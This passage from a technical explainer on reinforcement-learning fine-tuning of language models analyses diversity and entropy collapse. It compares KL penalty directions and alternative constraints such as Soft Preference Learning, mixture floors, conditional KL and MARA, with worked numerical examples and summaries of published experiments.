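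The formula is an approximation, but its predictions correlated moderately with the measured entropy changes, at between 0.39 and 0.42 for three models. In the paper's comparison, an earlier estimate by Cui and co-authors (2025) never had a correlation above 0.05. The paper attributes the difference to their assumption that entropy is the same across all prompts in a batch, which is rarely true.

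These tests leave out the KL penalty, but the formula suggests how a penalty would act when a developer subtracts it from the reward. It would immediately raise the advantage of any token the policy produces less often than the reference. If that token is already common in its context, entropy falls. The penalty can thus lower entropy wherever the reference is more confident than the policy. A similar effect might have contributed to the loss of diversity at high β in Kirk and colleagues' sweep, though they didn't report the token-level data needed to check.

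### More training, the same accuracy and fewer solved problems

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer than its accuracy justified. They made 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight sampled answers per problem and a KL coefficient of zero. They measured diversity by drawing 256 answers to each test problem and computing pass@k.

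Averaged over two difficult benchmarks, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose only slightly, from 37.3% after the fifth pass to 37.7% after the twentieth, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

By then, most of the training weight was on problems that the model already solved. The share from problems with at least seven correct answers out of eight rose from 16.0% at the start to 64.3% by the end. Further updates on these problems can hardly raise their success rate, but they keep increasing the probability of whichever correct answers the policy happens to sample most.

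Pass@256 fell overall because training lost more problems than it gained. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable within 256 attempts. When the researchers trained only on problems with no correct answers among the eight samples, pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above that of the original model. Those updates can only discourage wrong answers, so the result fits the finding that training on wrong answers keeps entropy high.

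They argue that one success in eight samples already shows that a problem is solved for the purposes of pass@256. This is a little too strong, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.5% would show at least one success in eight samples about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Their method allows for some of this uncertainty. In the reported experiments, it gives a problem with one success about 35% of the weight of a problem with none, and it drops problems with four or more successes from the update. With this weighting, pass@256 was at least as high as the original model's on all four benchmarks, but pass@1 was lower than under GRPO on all four.

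This experiment doesn't test a KL penalty, but we can estimate how large the penalty for losing a correct method would have been. Losing a method that the reference uses in 1% of its answers can raise the KL by as little as 0.01 nats, so at β = 0.001 the penalty would be 0.00001, far too small to affect training. The run may have reached a much larger KL because training also changed many other things, and a penalty on those changes might have slowed the loss of correct methods.

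The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens at each step. A rare method can be missing from such samples even if the model still gives it some probability. Their figures describe the diversity a user would see with those settings and may overstate how much the underlying distribution has lost.

### A larger β and a small KL are different evidence

In theory, a small reverse KL doesn't guarantee that a policy keeps its entropy. This seems to conflict with experiments in which stronger regularization towards the starting model preserved variety in SuperHF, and a larger β did so in the curiosity experiments.

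Both can be true because raising β changes which policy is optimal, while measuring the KL narrows down the possible policies only slightly. With a large enough β, the optimal policy is nearly identical to the reference and almost as varied. Policies with a KL of a few nats can still differ greatly, and the reward determines which of them training favours.

A larger β can even reduce the entropy of the optimal policy. For example, the canned answer in the earlier reference model might be a passable stock verse instead of an apology. A reward model scores this verse 0.8, one in every 10,000 of the other poems 1.0, and the rest zero.

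| β | KL | Probability of the stock verse | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.0 | 0.02 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 83 |

At β = 0.02, the optimal policy produces excellent poems almost every time, and there are 10^36 of them. These poems are rare under the reference, so the KL is 9 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty for that KL is too large. The stock verse earns slightly less reward but has a KL of only 3 nats, so the optimal policy switches to it and loses nearly all its entropy. At β = 1, the penalty outweighs even the stock verse's reward advantage, and the optimal policy stays close to the reference.

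From the first row to the second, a stronger penalty moves the policy closer to the reference and makes it far less diverse. Strengthening the penalty further, as in the third row, increases diversity again. Kirk and colleagues and Sun and colleagues could have reached different conclusions because they tested different parts of a curve like this one. They used different models and reward models, so there is no reason to expect the turning points to fall at the same β. Random variation between training runs could also explain the disagreement.

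None of these studies plots the entropy of whole responses against their KL, so they don't show how close real training comes to the lowest entropy possible at a given KL. Researchers could test this with existing methods by training the same model at several values of β, from very small to large enough to prevent almost any change, and repeating each run with different random seeds. For a fixed set of prompts, they would record the KL, the policy's entropy and the cross-entropy as totals per response, along with the reference's entropy. They would also need to sample answers and check their meaning, because entropy alone doesn't show whether the answers express many opinions or one opinion in many wordings.

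## Which other constraints would protect entropy or coverage?

Raising β strengthens both the entropy bonus and the penalty for surprisal under the reference. In the stock-verse example, the surprisal penalty made a low-entropy policy optimal. A developer can avoid this by weighting the two terms separately, using a different constraint, or changing the reward so that the best policy is varied.

### Separate weights for entropy and surprisal

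Slocum and colleagues call their version of the first approach *Soft Preference Learning*. The policy maximises

average reward + α H(π) − β CE(π,q)

With α = β this is the ordinary penalised objective. (Here α is the weight on entropy, not the exponent of the power distribution.) To find the best policy, write the objective as a single average over the policy's responses:

average of [r(y) + β log q(y) − α log π(y)]

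Now define π*(y) = q(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The first two terms in the bracket equal α log π*(y) + α log Z, so the objective becomes

α log Z − α KL(π‖π*)

This is largest when π = π*, which is proportional to [q(y) exp(r(y)/β)]^(β/α). The expression in brackets is the ordinary optimum before normalization, so Soft Preference Learning raises the ordinary optimum's probability for each whole response to the power β/α and then normalizes. The ratio α/β acts as a temperature. At a ratio of 2, a response that was 100 times as likely as another becomes 10 times as likely.

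Sampling temperature is usually applied one token at a time, which can change the ranking of whole responses and make nonsense common. Suppose that at some position one sensible token has a probability of 0.99, and 10,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 0.01 equally. A temperature of 1.5 raises the chance of nonsense at that position from 1% to 50%.

Separate weights make a loss of entropy more expensive. The objective is the same as

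average reward + (α − β) H(π) − β KL(π‖q)

so when α is larger than β, the policy gets an entropy bonus on top of the KL penalty. Take the canned-answer reference, with its 87.7 nats of entropy. With both weights at 0.1, a policy that always apologises pays 0.3 units of reward compared with one that stays at the reference. If α rises to 0.2, it pays 9.1 units. The price now grows with the entropy that the policy gives up.

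Coverage of a rare set gets much less protection. In the earlier example of a correct method that the reference uses 1% of the time, dropping the method lowers entropy by only 0.06 nats. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the total penalty for dropping it is about 0.007 units of reward.

### How much the extra entropy weight helps with opinions

Slocum and colleagues analyse what happens when raters disagree. If 80% of raters prefer one answer to another, a reward model that fits their choices gives the more popular answer a reward that is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. Suppose the reference model gives the two answers equal probability and β is 0.1.

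| Entropy weight α | Share of the majority answer under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary penalty) | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 80% |

Only at α = 1 does the best policy match the raters, and doubling the ordinary weight hardly helps.

Large values of α bring a different risk, which is that gibberish gets too much weight. If N equally likely responses have a total reference probability of a, raising each probability to the power s gives them a combined weight of a^s × N^(1−s). Suppose the reference almost always writes one of 10^40 equally likely poems, but one response in a million is gibberish, spread evenly over 10^100 strings. At a whole-response temperature of 2, where s = ½, the poems have a combined weight of 10^20 and the gibberish 10^47. With α = 0.2, the poems would need a reward more than 12 units higher than the gibberish's to match its combined weight.

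This didn't happen in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, who report that their models never produced mostly nonsense, even at a temperature of 11. The likely reason is that they didn't train to the exact optimum over all strings. They used a version of DPO, whose loss compares pairs of answers from a dataset. Both answers in a pair are normally fluent, so the loss doesn't directly push the model to make gibberish more likely.

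### What Soft Preference Learning did for Mistral-7B

In the chat experiment, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public set of human preferences and drew 16 answers to each of 500 held-out prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality, giving nine comparisons. Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off than DPO with an ordinary temperature in all nine, and a better trade-off than DPO with any of the common sampling cut-offs in six. Quality still fell once the temperature was high enough.

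A second experiment tested whether the added variety helps solve problems. The researchers sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from two mathematics benchmarks and counted a problem as solved if any solution was correct. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions, Soft Preference Learning at a temperature of 1.2 beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised sampling temperature by 4%. It matched standard DPO's 128-sample result with 84 samples.

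The models also became better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning the probability they assigned to an answer was closer to how often it was right. DPO made calibration worse than the base model's, but a modest increase in the entropy weight made it better than the base model's, at similar accuracy.

These results support using separate weights to increase diversity. They don't establish a minimum entropy, because α sets the penalty for losing entropy and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

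### What a forward KL budget guarantees

A finite forward KL rules out zero probability for anything the reference can produce, but it doesn't guarantee coverage, because the probability can still become extremely small.

Take a set A with reference probability a, and let s be the policy's probability of A. Grouping responses into those inside and outside A can only lower the divergence, so a forward KL of at most K requires

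a log(a/s) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − s)) ≤ K

The parts that don't involve s add up to −h(a), where h(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. The term (1 − a) log(1/(1 − s)) is never negative, so we can drop it. What remains is a log(1/s) ≤ K + h(a), or

s ≥ exp(−(K + h(a))/a)

For the 1% method, h(a) is 0.056. With a budget of 1 nat, the exponent is −1.056/0.01, and the floor is about e^(−106).

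| Reference probability of the set | Floor when forward KL is at most 1 nat | Floor when it is at most 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.000002 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 10^−46 | 0.0000002 |

A limit on forward KL guarantees a useful minimum probability only for sets of outputs that are common under the reference model. To be sure that a method the reference model uses 1% of the time keeps at least a tenth of that probability, a developer would have to hold the forward KL below 0.014 nats. With reverse KL, the limit would be 0.007 nats. Switching from reverse to forward KL therefore only doubles the limit, and both values are far below the few nats that developers have typically allowed.

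Forward KL doesn't protect entropy well either. Suppose a policy apologises 99% of the time and otherwise picks evenly from all the poems in the canned-answer example. Its forward KL is 4.2 nats, but its entropy has fallen from 87.7 nats to 1.0.

### Forward KL as a penalty

Under a penalty, unlike a budget, the amount of divergence depends on the reward. Huang and colleagues prove that a forward KL penalty can also leave nearly all the probability on one strategy. They treat each strategy as a single option with a fixed reward. If the best strategy has reference probability v, the optimum gives it probability at least 1 − ε once the reward gap divided by the penalty coefficient β reaches (1 − v)/ε.

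For reverse KL, the corresponding threshold grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so it is much easier to reach. The table uses the formulas for the optimum to compare the reward gaps, in multiples of β, that concentrate it when the reference uses two strategies equally often.

| Penalty | Gap that gives the better strategy 99% | Gap that gives it 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.8 | 2.9 |
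| Reverse KL | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Forward KL | 49.5 | 499.5 |

With the same coefficient, forward KL preserves the weaker strategy at much larger gaps, but at β = 0.001, a gap of 0.05 still reduces that strategy's probability to 1%. The Jensen–Shannon penalty is the weakest of the three in this comparison because the divergence never exceeds log 2, so the penalty is at most 0.69β even under total collapse. A developer could compensate with a larger β.

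Huang and colleagues trained reasoning models with reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties, but not with forward KL. Runs with either penalty could still lose accuracy abruptly late in training. In their remedy, *Mesh Learning*, another model first writes four short descriptions of different approaches to each training problem, and the policy attempts the problem with each one. For each approach, the method measures how much the average log-probability of successful solutions has grown since training began, and an added term penalises differences in growth between approaches.

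On AIME 2026, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% accuracy with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with either plain GRPO or GRPO with a reverse KL penalty. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to about four of them. Adding the descriptions to the other methods brought little or no improvement, so the descriptions alone don't explain the gain. The guarantee for Mesh Learning is weaker than the results. Every strategy keeps some probability if the training dynamics have a balance point where all of them survive, but Huang and colleagues don't claim that such a point always exists, and the probability can again be tiny.

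### Why forward KL did well in one set of trials

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report much better results from forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence. Before training, they sample eight answers to each problem from the starting model. A problem counts as nearly mastered if at least six are correct (seven for the stronger of their two main models). On those problems, they train only on the divergence term, using stored correct answers from the starting model. On all other problems, they train only on the reward.

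They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Bird, the benchmark it was trained for, and Spider, a related one. They also tested it on six mathematics benchmarks unrelated to the training. The figures are percentages. "One answer" is the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token, and the mathematics column averages pass@k for values of k from 8 to 64.

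| Model | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On the task the model was trained on, forward and reverse KL are practically tied at 16 samples, and both score below the starting model. They differ much more on the other tasks, where the forward KL run kept abilities that the reverse KL run lost. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics instead, pass@k averaged 54.4% with forward KL and 49.6% with reverse KL, compared with 55.1% before training.

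These results are consistent with the proof about strategy collapse, which concerns an objective where reward and penalty compete on the same problem. In these trials, the problems with a penalty have no reward term. The results show that rehearsing the starting model's correct answers helps preserve what it could do. They are weaker evidence about the direction of the KL alone, because the method also changes which problems carry a penalty and which responses training uses. The best Jensen–Shannon run also used a coefficient of 0.2, while the reverse KL run used 0.01, and reverse KL coefficients above 0.02 held back learning.

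The arrangement also leaves out the problems where coverage is most fragile. A problem that the starting model solves in 1% of its attempts will almost never count as nearly mastered, so nothing directly protects the one method that works. When Li and colleagues applied the divergence to the whole dataset, Pass@16 on Bird reached 76.6%, slightly above the starting model, but single-answer accuracy dropped to 57.4%, below that of plain GRPO.

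### A cap on how much rarer any response can become

A simple rule gives the floor that neither KL provides. Require that no response ever becomes more than 1/λ times rarer than it was under the reference:

q(y)/π(y) ≤ 1/λ for every response y

This is the same as π(y) ≥ λ q(y). Any policy that satisfies it is a mixture,

π = λ q + (1 − λ) ρ

where ρ is some other distribution over responses. A developer can therefore build such a policy without any special training. For each request, the system answers with the reference with probability λ, and with the trained model ρ otherwise.

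Summing the inequality over any set A gives π(A) ≥ λ q(A) for each prompt separately. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, so H(π) ≥ λ H(q) + (1 − λ) H(ρ) ≥ λ H(q).

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the trained model has collapsed completely onto the canned apology. The mixture's guaranteed entropy is 8.8 nats, and its actual entropy is 9.1. If the trained model has lost the 1% method, the mixture still uses it in at least one response per thousand. The mixture's pass@100 is about 10%, compared with 63% for the reference, and drawing 1,000 samples raises the chance of success to 63%. In general, a user needs at most 1/λ times as many samples from the mixture to see a given kind of response as often as with the reference.

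The cost in reward is easy to state too. Compared with using the trained model alone, the mixture loses

λ × (average reward under ρ − average reward under q)

If the trained model is right 90% of the time and the reference 50%, giving the reference a weight of λ = 0.1 in the mixture lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points. The floor also preserves responses that the developer wanted to remove. If the reference answers 2% of a certain kind of request harmfully, the mixture does so for at least 0.2% of them.

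The choice between models has to happen once per response. Mixing the next-token distributions at every step guarantees only that each token keeps at least λ times its reference probability, and these factors multiply. With λ = 0.1, a 100-token response could become 10^100 times rarer than under the reference model.

### KL among the correct responses only

An entropy floor on the whole policy has an awkward side effect when many of the reference's responses are wrong. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the policy's entropy by correctness. If the policy is correct with probability s, its entropy is

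h(s) + s × (entropy among correct responses) + (1 − s) × (entropy among wrong ones)

In their runs, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose wrong responses have 600 nats and correct ones have 200. Raising accuracy from 30% to 80% then lowers total entropy from about 480 nats to 280, even if the correct responses stay as varied as before. An entropy floor of 400 nats would either block that improvement or push the policy to make its responses more varied in some other way.

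Their alternative, *conditional KL*, penalises only KL(π_C‖q_C), where C is the set of correct responses and the subscript restricts each model to that set. Training can therefore raise the total probability of C without penalty, as long as it doesn't change the proportions among correct responses.

For a pass-or-fail reward, the exact optimum of the ordinary objective keeps those proportions, so conditional KL mainly protects against changes during training, before the model reaches that optimum. Huang, Yan and colleagues analyse a process in which a model repeatedly trains on its own samples and every sample gets the same reward. The updates average to zero, but under a concavity condition the random errors from finite samples still lower the expected entropy, and each step starts from the slightly narrower model that the previous step produced. In their experiments, entropy fell even when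 every response got a reward of −1.

To estimate the penalty, the algorithm takes the log-ratio of each correct response in a group and subtracts the average over the group's correct responses. If three correct responses have log-ratios of 2, 2 and 5 nats, the adjusted values are −1, −1 and 2. Training then discourages the third response, whose probability has grown the most, and encourages the other two. A group with fewer than two correct responses provides no signal. For a problem with a 1% success rate, this is true of about 99% of groups of 16.

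The trials used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on mathematics problems. A conditional KL penalty with a weight of 1 preserved entropy among correct responses about as well as an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.3, and reached higher accuracy. The advantage lasted for 20 passes through the data. On harder test problems, the model trained without a penalty lost much of its pass@k, and conditional KL did better than ordinary KL of similar strength.

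Conditional KL is still a reverse KL, so every earlier result applies within the set of correct responses. A policy can still collapse onto one common solution, or drop a rare method, at a small conditional KL. But the budget no longer has to cover improvements in accuracy, so a developer can make it much tighter.

### Giving every good response the same probability

Conditional KL preserves the reference's proportions among correct responses, including its neglect of rare ones. GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the optimum removes this imbalance. Their method, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), starts with a threshold for what counts as a good response. In each batch it picks an anchor z, the good response to which the reference gives the highest probability. Every good response y then gets the reward

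r(z) + β (log q(z) − log q(y))

and the others keep their original reward. We can check the effect by putting this into the formula for the ordinary optimum, q(y) exp(r(y)/β). The factor q(y) cancels, and every good response ends up with the same weight, q(z) exp(r(z)/β). If the good responses are a common answer and a rare one, the best policy gives each of them half of the total.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that propose molecules. In their small simulations it worked with either direction of KL. It also needs no separate measure of diversity, since the reference's log-probabilities are already available.

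MARA treats individual responses equally, but not necessarily ideas or methods. If one method has 10^30 acceptable wordings and another has 10^20, the best policy uses the second about once in ten billion responses. Cancelling q(y) also removes the penalty for text that is improbable under the reference, as long as the text passes the threshold. At β = 0.001, a correct solution with 200 nats more surprisal than the anchor gets an extra 0.2 units of reward. This bonus is useful when the extra surprisal comes from an original argument, but could be harmful when it comes from irrelevant padding and the checker examines only the final answer.

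### When policy entropy cannot fall

An entropy floor can fail to protect the variety of an image generator's pictures. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it in steps. Reinforcement learning commonly treats each step as a random choice, in which the network computes a centre and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a preset size. A Gaussian's entropy depends only on its spread, and training changes only the centres. By the chain rule, the entropy of the whole sequence of steps therefore stays exactly constant, however the pictures change.

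Suppose an early step samples a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the later steps draw a dog if the number is positive and a cat if it is negative. The reference draws each half of the time. If training moves the mean to 2, the generator draws a dog 97.7% of the time. The reverse KL is 2²/2, or 2 nats, but the entropy of the early step is still 1.42 nats.

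The network can even learn to ignore the noise from earlier steps, so that every sequence ends in almost the same picture. Policy entropy would stay constant because the random numbers drawn along the way are as varied as before. A developer would have to compare the finished pictures to notice the loss of variety.
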